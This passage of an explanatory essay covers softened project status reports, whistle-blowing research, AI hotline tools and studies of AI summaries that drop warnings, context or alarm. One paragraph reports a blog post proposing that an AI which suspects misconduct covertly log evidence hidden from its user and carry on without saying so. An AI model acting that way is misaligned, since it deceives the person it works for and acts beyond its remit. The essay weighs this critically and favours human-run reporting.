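- Managers of a late project kept delivering numbered releases on schedule by putting less into each one, without saying so in their reports.
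- A team told the board that $500,000 was for data records, then spent much of it on hardware and other items.
- Somebody reported contractors' costs at the budgeted $60 an hour regardless of what the agency was paying them.
- Agencies split work into pieces small enough to escape the board's attention.

The training report is pure softening, because every fact was there. Spending money under the wrong label is closer to a lie.

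Auditors had learned to distrust a report if the intermediate dates slipped while the end date stayed the same, or if last month's planned achievements disappeared without explanation. They also thought that late reports were more often inaccurate. When two of them rated their confidence in the reports from 33 projects over two months, the most common rating was 70%, and no report got 100%. The auditors were uncomfortable calling the inaccurate reporting lying, and one said that people were just withholding.

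Thompson and colleagues' survey of 91 government professionals seems to conflict with the finding that scrutiny can backfire, since people slanted their reports more on projects that lacked controls. Both findings may hold if clear rules affect reporting differently from suspicious questions. On the only project without misreporting, staff had agreed with the auditors on what a report should contain. The board also questioned managers in public meetings, which few companies do, and some managers felt humiliated. Keil and colleagues do not claim that scrutiny always backfires.

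### Feeding softened reports to a summarizer

A summarizer cannot recover a detail that was removed to soften a report, just as it cannot recover a warning that nobody wrote down. Telling the summarizer to assume that managers are optimistic would not solve the problem. In the example of the 100 projects, this instruction would cast doubt on 64 green markers to catch eight misleading ones, and it would make the gloomy reports even gloomier.

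Burying a fact works only while nobody reads closely. The training report had the deadline in one place and the training figures in another, so a short summary that kept the headline and dropped the details would remove a warning that was already hard to find. But a summarizer given enough space and told to check the figures against the deadline could do the multiplication that the auditors did not do, and could read as far as row 14 of Appendix C.

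If the summarizer had access to previous months' reports, it could apply the auditors' tests and point out that three intermediate dates had moved while the launch date had not, or that a milestone promised in January was missing from February's report. It would be less able to challenge the $500,000 for data records, because the only contrary evidence was in purchasing documents or had not been written down.

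A summarizer that checks reports in this way becomes an auditor, and teams may treat it as one. The state's auditors had more than 100 checks and kept the list secret because they thought agencies would write their reports to suit it. Such secrecy is hard to keep with software. A team lead who has the same summarizer can test a report on it before sending the report up, and rewrite until the summary no longer mentions the failover tests. To break a cycle of distrust, Keil and colleagues instead recommend that each side learn the other's techniques, which they expect would lead to fewer tactics and make them easier to detect. They had not tried this, and the auditors they interviewed were human.

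## Whistle-blowing: warnings that go around the chain of command

The engineer who reported two failed failover tests might later see a company slide assuring partner banks that failover had passed. The engineer could complain to the team lead again, call the company's ethics hotline, or write to a director or a regulator. Going around the team lead is whistle-blowing, which means reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, usually outside the normal reporting line.

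Researchers mostly use a definition that the management scholars Near and Miceli proposed in 1985 in *Organizational Dissidence*. They define a whistle-blower as a current or former member of an organization who lacks the authority to stop "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under the employer's control and discloses them to someone who may be able to act. A failed test is bad news but involves no wrongdoing, so it isn't one of these practices, although telling the banks that the test passed probably is.

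Scholars disagree about whether a complaint has to leave the organization to count as whistle-blowing. Near and Miceli include internal complaints, provided the person tells someone other than, or in addition to, the immediate supervisor. Norwegian researchers also count a report to a supervisor, which they call "weak" whistle-blowing, and they call further escalation "strong", according to *What Happens After Whistleblowing?*, a review of 34 studies by Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues (2025).

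Leaking means giving confidential information to outsiders, for any reason. An employee who sells the launch date to a competitor is leaking but not whistle-blowing. An engineer who calls an internal hotline is only whistle-blowing, while one who sends the false slide to a newspaper is doing both.

### How many people see misconduct and report it

A justified complaint to a hotline is evidence that ordinary reports either left out the news or took it to someone who did nothing. *The Global Business Ethics Survey* (Ethics & Compliance Initiative, 2023), which surveyed 75,495 employees in 42 countries through an online panel, gives some idea of how often people have something to complain about. In the median country, 65% had seen what they believed was misconduct in the past year. Of those, 72% had reported it, and 46% of the people who reported it felt that someone had retaliated against them.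 In a country at the median on all three questions, about 47 of every 100 employees would have reported misconduct and about 22 would have felt punished for it.

The 65% figure depends heavily on the question, which covered 26 specific types of misconduct. In a survey of over 12,000 employees in 16 countries, described in The Star's *Ethical misconduct at work is not always reported* (2024), only 25% had been aware of misconduct or illegal activity in the last year. Estimates of how many witnesses stay silent vary too. Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), which draws on 1.2 million employee responses from 98 companies, found that half of those who witness misconduct don't report it.

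Organizations substantiated only 18% of retaliation complaints in 2024, according to JD Supra's *Signals Show Heightened Stress on Workplace Cultures*. Some of the other complaints were presumably mistaken. But the Ethics & Compliance Initiative notes that the form of retaliation people most often perceive is exclusion, and it is hard to prove why someone is no longer invited to meetings.

Employees who report wrongdoing mostly do so internally and don't want to embarrass their employer, according to *Internal Reporting*, a guide from the business-ethics research group Ethical Systems. The guide adds that when organizations punish or discourage internal reporting, bad practices tend to get worse until somebody goes to the press or a government agency. If a manager or an AI summary drops an internal complaint, the company may therefore later see it reported in the press.

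### Who exposes fraud, and what it costs them

The best-known study of whistle-blowing, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), covers 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, drawn from shareholder lawsuits that did not look frivolous. The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the fraud. In 152 cases, it was someone other than the company's management or board. Employees exposed 17% of these, more than any other group, while auditors exposed about 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, 7%.

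Employees blew the whistle although they seldom benefited. The paper gives both 37% and 45% as the share who hid their identity. Of those whose names were known, 82% said they had lost their job, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly altered. Only 27 cases involved employees, so the 82% is about 14 people out of 17. The true harm from speaking up may be greater, since people who expected to suffer most would have kept quiet and never entered the sample.

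Money made employees more likely to expose fraud. US law gives people who expose fraud against the government 15 to 30% of what it recovers, which matters most in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% elsewhere. Dyck and colleagues also found that employees in industries with taller hierarchies were less likely to blow the whistle. They had suspected that people in flatter firms see more of what executives do. If that is right, a company that removes middle managers may get more whistle-blowers, even if the wider gap in rank makes engineers more timid in their ordinary reports.

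These frauds became public, and many were scandals. Across a broader range of cases, tips expose an even larger share of frauds. In a 2026 study of workplace fraud, 43% of frauds came to light after a tip, and more than half of the tips came from employees, according to Professional Security's *Fraud red flags and losses* (2026). The typical fraud had run for 12 months before it was discovered.

Doubt that anything will change seems to keep people silent at least as much as fear of retaliation does. Near and Miceli cite a 1981 survey of US federal employees in which about 80% named the effectiveness of reporting as one of the two things most likely to make them report wrongdoing, while about 40% named protection from retaliation. They also cite research in which complainants' willingness to file again depended on whether they thought managers' attitudes had changed and was not closely related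 to whether they had suffered retaliation.

Surveys of what people say they would do should be read with some caution. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. Features of the person, the setting and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to whether people intended to blow the whistle than to whether they did. Features of the setting were the best predictors of retaliation. A vendor's finding that employees "would be comfortable" using a new reporting tool measures intention, which may differ from what they do.

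### Chatbots and models on the hotline

A hotline today is usually a web form, an email address or a telephone number, often run by an outside company. AI can take complaints, or sort and summarize those already received.

Case IQ's *AI and Whistleblowing Through the Employee Lens*, a survey by a company that sells case-management software, found that US employees would be more comfortable reporting an incident to an AI chatbot or voice bot than to human resources. That is plausible, since employees using a chatbot don't have to face another person's reaction or worry that the person taking the report is friends with the accused. But 83% thought companies should have to explain how their reporting tools use AI, and some respondents worried that a report could be traced to them or misinterpreted.

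The worry about tracing is reasonable. The Signals Network, a group that supports whistle-blowers, warns in *Whistleblowers, Stop Talking to Generative AI Chatbots* that an employer in a legal dispute could request chatbot logs. Attorney-client privilege would not necessarily protect those logs, even if the whistle-blower had shared them with a lawyer. The warning applies most clearly to an employee who rehearses a complaint with a general assistant before deciding whether to make it. A new reporting channel does not automatically feel safer, either. In Gao's experiment in *Technology Advancements for Whistleblowing Reporting Platforms*, people saw no significant difference in anonymity between reporting online and reporting by phone.

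The case for sorting reports with AI depends on how many there are. The 4,052 organizations in a database kept by the hotline provider NAVEX received 2.37 million reports in 2025, with a median of 1.65 per 100 employees, according to TheCorporateCounsel.net's *Whistleblowing* (2026). At that rate, the company with 343 engineers, which has 400 people including managers, would get six or seven reports a year, and one person could read them all in a morning. A company with 100,000 employees would get about 1,650. Organizations are also taking longer to resolve cases, according to NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Executive Summary and Regional Data Highlights* (2026).

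An opinion article, Training Journal's *How AI is transforming whistleblower culture at work*, suggests that AI could review and summarize reports and flag high-risk misconduct, with no human review until an inquiry is necessary. But whether an inquiry looks necessary would then depend on the model's flag. If the model rates the engineer's complaint as a technical disagreement about testing, no one reads it or learns that the rating was wrong. The engineer hears nothing back and concludes that hotlines are useless, a belief that is a major reason people stay quiet.

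Letting the model set the order in which people read complaints would be safer, because a wrong rating would then delay a complaint by days instead of losing it. Probably the best reason to use a model is that it could notice when complaints from three sites in different months describe the same supplier, which a tired reader of 1,650 reports might miss.

### Detail that proves the case and names the reporter

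An investigator needs dates, places and names, and those often show who wrote the complaint. *Silencing the Risk, Not the Whistle* (Staufer, Pallas and Berendt, 2024) illustrates this with an invented employee, Jane Doe, whose manager pours a toxic resin into a sink. One version of her report gives the manager's name, the date, the room, the substance and the shape of the sink. An investigator could check all of it, but the company's records could narrow the author down to the five or so people in the manager's group. Another version says it happened after "our group meeting", which identifies Jane if only she stayed behind. The vaguest version, which says that somebody poured a liquid into a receptacle on some date, has too little detail to trace to Jane or to investigate.

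Staufer and colleagues built a tool that marks risky words, lets the whistle-blower adjust how risky each one is, and replaces them with vaguer ones. A language model then rewrites the result in neutral prose, which also hides the author's style. They tested the style-hiding on film reviews by 62 people. Software that guesses authors from their writing was right 98.81% of the time on the originals and 31.22% after rewriting, while the text kept up to 73.1% of its meaning on a standard measure of similarity. Random guessing would be right 1.6% of the time, so the rewritten reviews still revealed a good deal about who wrote them. Film reviews also lack the details an investigator might need, such as room numbers, so the similarity score is a poor guide to whether an allegation could still be checked after rewriting.

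Deleting names alone protects people much less than they assume. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) found that a commercial Microsoft tool for removing personal identifiers left 74% of the information in a medical dataset unprotected.

In the payment project, perhaps two people ran the failover tests, so any summary that mentions the tests marks both as possible sources, however neutral its style. Leaving the tests out would remove the complaint itself. Since rewording can't solve this, the organization has to decide who reads which version. A trained investigator outside the project can read the original, and everyone else can read a vaguer version that the engineer has approved. A summarizer is well suited to drafting the vaguer version.

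### A complaint about the person who reads the summary

Suppose the engineer's complaint is about the executive, who approved the false slide, and the executive receives a monthly AI summary of hotline complaints. If the summary includes the complaint, the executive will learn of it before anyone has secured the evidence. The engineer is also in the most danger in this case. Edirisinghe and colleagues report that retaliation is more comprehensive when the wrongdoer is more powerful and the wrongdoing more serious.

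Organizations need to route complaints before anyone summarizes them. US law already requires publicly traded companies to provide an anonymous channel to the board's audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts. Software can easily divert a complaint away from an executive it names. Diverting one that refers only to "whoever signed off the bank slides" is harder, and a language model with access to the organization chart could do better than a search for names. When the model can't tell whom a complaint concerns, the complaint should go to the committee.

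Even when a complaint is withheld from an executive, small details can reveal that it exists. If the executive's summary says the hotline received seven complaints but describes only six, the executive knows one is being held back and can guess why. An executive whose staff run the summarizer may also be able to read its logs or change its instructions, so the committee should control both.

The audit committee is no guarantee either. In EY's *Global Integrity Report*, 43% of board members said that in the last two years they had chosen not to report concerns about misconduct, compared with 19% of employees. The accused executive may also be innocent. Edirisinghe and colleagues found that 31 of their 34 studies looked only at the whistle-blower's side, and they worry that policies built on such research may neglect the rights of the accused. An investigator should tell the executive about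 the allegation and hear their answer once the evidence is safe.

### Evidence of fraud in routine reports

A summarizer may also find wrongdoing that nobody has complained about. In Keil and colleagues' study, somebody reported a flat $60 an hour for contractors. A summarizer with access to both the status reports and the invoices might notice that the figures disagree while preparing an ordinary monthly digest, and the person who asked for the digest might be the one who entered the $60.

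The Strange Attractor blog post *AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes that an AI that suspects misconduct should record the evidence where reviewers can see it but the user can't, and continue the task without announcing its suspicions. The post leaves open whom the AI should tell. Internal channels can fail when the misconduct involves senior people, an external report could expose sensitive company information, and unreliable reports could bring unwarranted scrutiny.

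The strongest reason for caution is that summarizers are unreliable. A summarizer might read 20,000 reports a year, ten of which contain evidence of fraud. If it catches all ten and wrongly flags just one in 200 of the rest, it will raise about 100 false alarms, and only one flag in eleven will be real. An auditor could check 110 flags in a year, but a regulator who received them would soon stop reading, and about 100 innocent teams would have been accused.

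The summarizer should therefore send its findings to an internal auditor whom the organization has named in advance, or to the chair of the audit committee when the evidence involves the auditor or the auditor's superiors. It should describe the mismatch ("the report gives $60 an hour, the invoices average $85") and let a person judge whether it is fraud, because there may be an agreed rate or a late correction that the summarizer doesn't have access to. A person should also decide whether to report the matter outside the organization. The summarizer would then resemble the overseers Near and Miceli describe, whose job requires them to report wrongdoing, more than a lone employee taking a risk. The drawback is that teams will know about this arrangement and may become as defensive as the ones that faced human auditors.

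### If everyone could read the summary

An organization could show the executive's summary to everyone whose work it covers. At present, an engineer doesn't know whether the executive read "failover failed twice" or "some failover issues". If engineers could see the summary, they could point out that a warning was missing, which takes much less courage than calling a hotline. Some people who now go around the chain of command would probably ask for a correction instead.

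This would help least with the matters that most need a whistle-blower. Few people will add "the director misled the banks" to a page that the director and 400 colleagues can read. Team leads may also soften their reports more if their peers will see the result. And once everybody has read a summary, it carries more authority, so someone who contradicts it in March must explain why they didn't object in January.

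Showing engineers the summaries of their warnings might increase whistle-blowing to outsiders. An engineer who can see that the warning reached the executive intact, and that the launch is going ahead anyway, has no reason to try another internal route. Going outside would be uncomfortable for the company, but at least the engineer would be responding to an informed decision rather than an omission in the summary. If the summary did omit the warning, sharing it helps only if corrections go to a person who can change it. If the same model summarizes the corrections, it could omit the warning again.

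## Accurate summaries that leave out the warning

A summary can omit the engineer's warning without including anything false, even if nobody withholds or softens anything. The version that mentioned only "failover tests last week" did this.

Researchers judge summaries by three standards. Besides being faithful, a summary should have no omissions, meaning that it keeps what its reader needs, and cause no decision flip, meaning that its reader makes the same decision as someone who read the source. The table applies all three standards to invented summaries of the engineer's note, on the assumption that an executive who read the whole note would postpone the launch until someone found out why failover was failing.

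| Summary | Faithful? | Free of omissions? | Same decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment system will probably go live on 1 March, after failover tests last week. | Yes | No, the failures are missing | No, the executive launches |
| Failover failed three tests last week, cause unknown. If it failed in use, payments would stop. Launch is probably 1 March. | No, it failed two | Yes | Yes |
| Failover failed its tests last week. If it failed in use, payments would stop. | Yes | No, the date and the unknown cause are missing | Probably |

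Someone who checked only faithfulness would approve the summary that leads to a risky launch and reject the one that miscounts the tests. The number of missing facts isn't a reliable guide to harm either. The last summary omits two, but the executive probably knows the launch date already and would postpone anyway.

### Checking a summary claim by claim

The usual way to measure faithfulness is to split a summary into small claims and test each one against the source. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), a language model split 10,270 summary sentences into about five claims each, and a sentence counted as faithful only if the source supported all of its claims. For a whole summary, the score is usually a fraction:

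> faithfulness = claims that the source supports ÷ all claims in the summary

The summary that mentions "failover tests last week" but not that they failed makes two claims: the system will probably go live on 1 March, and failover tests took place last week. The engineer's note supports both, so the score is 2 ÷ 2, or 100%. Deleting the mention of the tests would leave one supported claim, and the score would still be 100%. Leaving out the failure doesn't lower the score because the score counts only claims that appear in the summary.

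A claim-by-claim check is still worth running because it should catch invented claims. If a summarizer made up a reassuring cause for the failed tests, that would hide the warning as much as omitting them would. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), one annotator scored 51 AI summaries of clinical trials on six aspects of faithfulness, and unsupported claims were the worst problem, averaging 1.55 on a scale where 3 is best.

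Finding what a summary left out requires splitting the source into facts and looking for each one in the summary. The engineer's note contains about six facts: the probable launch date, last week's tests, that they failed, that there were two failures, the unknown cause, and the risk to payments. The summary includes two of them, a coverage of 33%. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) describes a way to automate this comparison, including filtering the facts for relevance. For status reports, the filtering is the hard part, because someone has to judge which facts mattered. A seven-page summary of 343 pages has to leave out nearly everything, so low coverage indicates a problem only if the missing facts mattered.

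Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, avoided this difficulty by using Formula 1 racing, where timing data can supply a complete list of the relevant facts, such as the laps on which a driver stopped for tyres. Six AI models explained racing decisions in three languages. In Portuguese, xAI's Grok 4.3 had the highest faithfulness score, 0.89, but it covered only 0.46 of the relevant facts and came last on a measure combining the two. In English, where a content filter had blocked about a third of the questions, it covered 0.84 of the facts with a faithfulness score of 0.88. The faithfulness scores alone would not have shown that coverage in Portuguese was only a little over half that in English.

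### Asking a second model what is missing

One possible remedy is to give another model the original text and the summary and ask whether the summary leaves out anything important. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the notes that AI "scribes" write from recordings of medical consultations. It cites three earlier audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of the errors in such notes.

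The researchers built pairs of notes that were identical except for a single error in one of them. They had a checking model score both notes against the transcript, using eight different designs. Depending on the design, the model scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would have given 50%. When the researchers told the model to look for missing information as well, and to answer yes or no, it flagged about 40% of the notes with an omission but also 32% of the notes without one.

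Fox and colleagues suggest that omissions are harder to catch than false claims because the checking model has no sentence to compare with the source. They got better results by having a model list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note. The most sensitive version caught 36.9% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the clean notes. The eight original designs had to answer without reasoning first, to match the budgets of checks in daily use, and a current model with more time might do better. Doctors are not obviously better. In another study the researchers cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught only a quarter to a third of omissions, and about the same share of factual errors.

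Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, tested a different method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, which are closer to status reports. They changed one fact in the source and measured how much less probable the same summary became under a language model. In the payment note, changing "failed twice" to "passed twice" would make a summary that mentioned the failures much less probable, but would hardly affect "after failover tests last week". On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method scored between 0.764 and 0.825, depending on the model, while the best method that only compared the texts scored 0.640. But after an adjustment for the effect of rewording alone, the new method's score fell to about 0.6. It also needs someone to name the fact to test, so it is little help to a reader who doesn't already know that the failover failures matter.

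In *OmitEHR*, Lin and Welch (2026) describe software that partly addresses this problem in hospitals. It uses summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were common to learn which sentences in a patient's notes they tend to include. It then lists sentences of that kind that are missing from an AI summary, at a cost of $0.03 to $0.13 per summary. A company could train similar software on its managers' old reports, but it would learn the managers' habits, including any habit of leaving out failed tests.

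### Summaries that changed investment decisions

Researchers can also test the decision directly, without a list of important facts. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, using financial documents from companies in the S&P 100, an index of large US firms. They used the sections of 300 quarterly filings in which managers discuss results, and 297 transcripts of the calls in which executives present results to investors.

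The AI model GPT-5.4-mini condensed each document into 20 bullet points, about 4% of the original length. Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then acted as decision-makers. Each read either the original or the summary and estimated the probability that the text pointed to a loss of more than 5% on the company's shares in the next quarter (bear), a gain of more than 5% (bull), or something in between (neutral). The researchers averaged three readings and counted the most probable label as the decision. The flip rate is the share of documents on which the summary and the source led to different decisions:

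> Flip = (1/N) × Σ 1[decision from summary *i* ≠ decision from source *i*]

N is the number of documents, and the term in brackets is 1 when the two decisions differ and 0 when they match. A model can also change its answer when it reads the same document again, so the researchers measured that too. Rereading changed the decision on 7.0% of the filings (21 out of 300), and reading the summary changed it on 31.5% (roughly 95). For the earnings calls, the rates were 5.7% and 24.9%.

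Longer summaries did not solve the problem. The researchers varied the length from 5 to 40 bullets on 150 of the documents, and flips remained well above the rereading rate even at 40 bullets.

To see what the summaries had lost, the researchers used language models to split the documents into single facts and label each one. Headline facts carried the main signal, such as a rise in revenue. Context facts changed how a reader should interpret a headline. Examples include a caveat, a comparison with last year or an offsetting cost. The rest was boilerplate. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but 9% of those in the summaries. In the engineer's case, the "probably", the two failed tests and the unknown cause are context for the headline "launch 1 March".

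The researchers then added missing facts back to the summaries that had flipped a decision. Restoring context facts brought back the original decision for 37% of the filings whose decisions had flipped, while adding the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts did so for 16% to 19%. Missing context therefore seems to explain some of the flips. The gap was smaller for the earnings calls, where the summaries had kept most of the context.

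### What the flips mean for bad news

The decision-makers in this study were models instructed to ignore everything they knew beyond the text. An executive who remembers last spring's outage might resist a misleading summary better, or might read it less carefully. The study also measured agreement with the original document, not whether the decisions were correct. In a separate test inside a commercial forecasting product, predictions based on summaries from the researchers' best method matched actual share returns 8.3% better than predictions based on the full documents.

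The errors moved decisions towards "bear" with some summarizing models and towards "bull" with others, and any two models led to different decisions on about a quarter of the documents. The study is therefore evidence that summaries lose qualifications, but not that they lose bad news in particular.

In status reports, though, a summary that drops qualifications may often drop the bad news. A typical report opens with a date or a green marker and mentions the trouble afterward as a condition or caveat, especially if a manager has softened the report. A summarizer that dropped reassuring and worrying qualifications equally often would therefore make most projects look healthier than they are. It would make a project look worse if the report opened with a failed test and then added that the test equipment had been faulty. No one can infer the size of either effect from financial filings. An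 audit of AI browser summaries has examined a separate problem, in which the summary keeps the warning but makes it sound milder.

### Lost limits in science and weak agreement with people

Summaries also lose qualifications outside finance. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether the summaries had broadened claims by turning a finding about the patients in one trial into a finding about patients in general, putting a past result in the present tense, or turning a description into a recommendation.

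One study, for instance, concluded that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option", although the study's conclusion did not mention safety. A strict claim-by-claim check might catch this, but a lenient one might miss it, just as it might accept "the system will go live" as a version of "will probably go live".

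DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B made broader claims than the source text in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries experts wrote for a medical journal's digest. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly in breadth from the articles, and the three Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts they condensed. A text can therefore be shortened without losing the limits of a finding. The models date from early 2025 or before, so these rates are a poor guide to current models.

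A summarizer also has to choose which facts to include. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025) had 13 models summarize documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. They treated the information a model kept in its shortest summaries as what it ranked highest, and compared that ranking with importance ratings from 18 experts. The correlation averaged 0.24, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

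Part of the reason is that the experts disagreed with one another, particularly about astrophysics papers, where the correlation between them was only 0.16. For meeting transcripts it was 0.60, and several of the models came close, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.59. Of the four kinds of text, meeting transcripts are the most like status reports, so the average probably understates how well a summarizer's priorities would match a manager's.

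Less reassuringly, asking a model what matters was a poor way to predict what its summaries would keep. In one astrophysics example, the model rated a study's limitations 3.6 out of 5 for importance, but its summaries covered them so rarely that they scored 1.1 on the same scale. (The experts gave limitations only 2.3, so people may drop them too.) Each model also kept nearly the same kinds of information every time it ran. An executive who suspects that a summary left something out will therefore gain little by asking the same model to summarize again, and may do better with a different one.

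### Which instructions help

Lee and colleagues tried two remedies, and both reduced flips. One was a prompt that told the model to keep whatever gave each point its meaning, such as the comparison behind a number or a caveat that changed its interpretation. With the length still fixed at 20 bullets, flips on the filings fell from 31.5% to 21.2%. On the earnings calls they fell only from 24.9% to 22.1%, a drop that could be due to chance.

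The other remedy had two models each write a summary with the better prompt. An AI agent then searched the original document wherever the two summaries disagreed and chose the summary that exaggerated less. Flips fell to 19.5% on the filings and 19.9% on the calls, but the improvement over the better prompt alone was not statistically significant. In early trials, letting the agent edit the summaries made the results worse, so the researchers only let it choose between them.

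In one example, the agent chose between two summaries of an earnings call by the defence company Lockheed Martin. On the call, managers had described Golden Dome, a planned US missile defence system, as an opportunity they could not yet put a figure on, and warned that they could not rule out further problems on older helicopter and missile programmes. One summary listed Golden Dome as a main source of new growth and left out the warning about the older programmes. A decision model given this summary chose "bull". The same model chose "neutral" when given either the original or the other summary, which kept both qualifications. The agent picked the summary with the qualifications.

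Together, the better prompt and the audited choice removed about half of the filing flips that rereading could not explain. Roughly one filing in five still flipped. In a chain with several summarizers, each new summary can lose context that the previous one kept.

Other seemingly sensible instructions have backfired. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of an overly broad claim roughly doubled. When Santillana asked models to state every fact the data supported, average coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47. The prompt that worked named the kind of information to keep. A similar instruction for status reports might be "For every date or status, keep the test result, condition or open question it depends on." This is a guess by analogy, because all three experiments used other kinds of text, so a company would need to test it on its own reports.

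### The slide about Columbia's tiles

People also write accurate summaries that hide a warning. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the wing. Engineers studied the possible damage while the shuttle was in orbit and presented their results to NASA officials on slides. On 1 February, Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

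The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reproduces one of the slides, with comments by Edward Tufte of Yale, an expert on presenting information. The slide was titled "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", which a hurried reader could take to mean that the shuttle's protective tiles were safer than the calculations suggested. According to Tufte, "conservatism" referred to the choice of test models, not the predicted damage.

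The last line of the slide gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches for the test. The engineers were relying on a model calibrated on pieces 640 times smaller than the one that hit Columbia, though later analysis put the ratio at 400. Tufte proposed retitling the slide "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models."

The slide would probably have passed a claim-by-claim check, and it included the crucial number. But the number was at the bottom of eleven short sentences arranged in six levels, under a title that suggested the opposite conclusion. The board thought it easy to see how a senior manager could read the slide without realizing that it concerned a threat to the crew's lives. The briefing also got shorter as it moved up the organization. It took 40 minutes for engineers and mission staff, even after cuts to fit the schedule, and the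 team in charge of the flight gave the subject three minutes.

A clearer slide might not have saved the crew. Managers had already refused the engineers' request for pictures of the wing, and the person leading the flight team's meetings hurried to conclude that there was no danger. But an instruction to keep each claim with the comparison needed to understand it would have put "640 times larger than the test" next to "conservatism", where it would have been much harder to miss.

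## Whether AI summaries make trouble sound less urgent

A summary can keep every important fact in a warning and still make the trouble sound milder than its author did. Suppose the engineer on the payment system had added two sentences to Friday's note:

> I'm really worried about this one. I've asked the network team for help three times and nobody has come back to me.

A summarizer might turn the whole note into "Failover failed two tests, cause unknown. Payments would stop if it failed in use. Launch is probably 1 March. The team has requested network support." This summary would pass a claim-by-claim check, and an executive could work out from it what might go wrong. But it leaves out the engineer's worry and the frustration of asking three times.

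Worry, frustration and pleas for help show how serious and urgent the author thinks the trouble is. An engineer who has watched the tests and read the code can fit only a little of that knowledge into a short note. The engineer's alarm is a rough guide to what the note leaves out, especially if the engineer rarely complains. An executive with seven pages to read may also use signs of alarm to decide which problem to deal with first.

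### Blocked work at a software firm

The closest field evidence comes from *Lost in Smoothing* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of an online software provider that used AI to generate project status reports. With AI-generated reports, team members collaborated less on blocked tasks (those that cannot continue until somebody removes an obstacle) and resolved fewer of the blockages.

The researchers identify two mechanisms, one following the other. First, the AI-generated reports contained fewer cues of distress, so the blockages seemed less urgent, the descriptions read less like requests for help, and fewer colleagues stepped in. Second, team members had fewer of the conversations in which they had worked out what was wrong and removed the blockages. The collaboration that still took place therefore solved less than it did when people wrote the reports.

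Better wording might counter the first mechanism but would do little about the second. If the engineer has to describe the failover problem personally, someone may ask a question, and the answer may reveal the cause. An automatic report removes one chance for that exchange.

*Lost in Smoothing* is a short conference paper about a single firm. Its abstract gives the direction of each effect but not the size, and it does not explain how the firm adopted AI reports. That matters because the teams that adopted them first may have differed from the others in ways that also affected how they handled blocked work.

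The paper also concerns help within teams, not news reaching executives, and the effect on executives could be larger or smaller. It could be smaller because a plea for help is aimed at colleagues, while an executive may care more about the threat to payments than about anybody's tone. But an executive three levels up may have only the text, while colleagues have other ways to notice that someone is stuck, such as seeing them at their desk at nine in the evening, so the effect could also be larger.

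### What browser summaries do to the tone of the news

There is much more data on news articles. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) tested the AI summaries built into the web browsers Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. They collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 political articles from 15 US outlets, using each browser's standard summary function instead of writing a prompt, much as a busy executive would. AI models then checked the summaries against the articles and labeled both for negativity, anger and fear.

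On average, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences in a summary and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining sentences contained something the article did not confirm, often because of loose paraphrasing or added background. The tone changed more than the facts did:

| Emotion | Articles with it whose summary had less | Articles without it whose summary had some |
|---|---|---|
| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% |
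| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

Strong feelings faded most in the summaries. By the researchers' labels, 791 articles were strongly angry, but only 37 of Edge's summaries, 118 of Chrome's and 249 of Comet's were. Strong fear fell from 1,887 articles to 963 summaries in Edge, 1,296 in Chrome and 1,520 in Comet, while the number of texts with moderate fear hardly changed. An executive might therefore still see that an engineer is concerned, but not how concerned.

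The difference between anger and fear is fairly good news for warnings, because anger in a status report is often about who is to blame, while fear is about what might happen. A summary that left out the engineer's irritation with the network team but kept the worry about payments might be better for everyone. In the audit, nearly four-fifths of the articles that expressed fear had summaries that expressed at least as much.

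A loss of emotion is easier to detect in news, though, because journalists write to hold strangers' attention and their articles contain plenty of emotion. A team lead who has already softened a report may have left only one trace of alarm in it, perhaps the word "unfortunately", and a summary that drops that word removes all the alarm.

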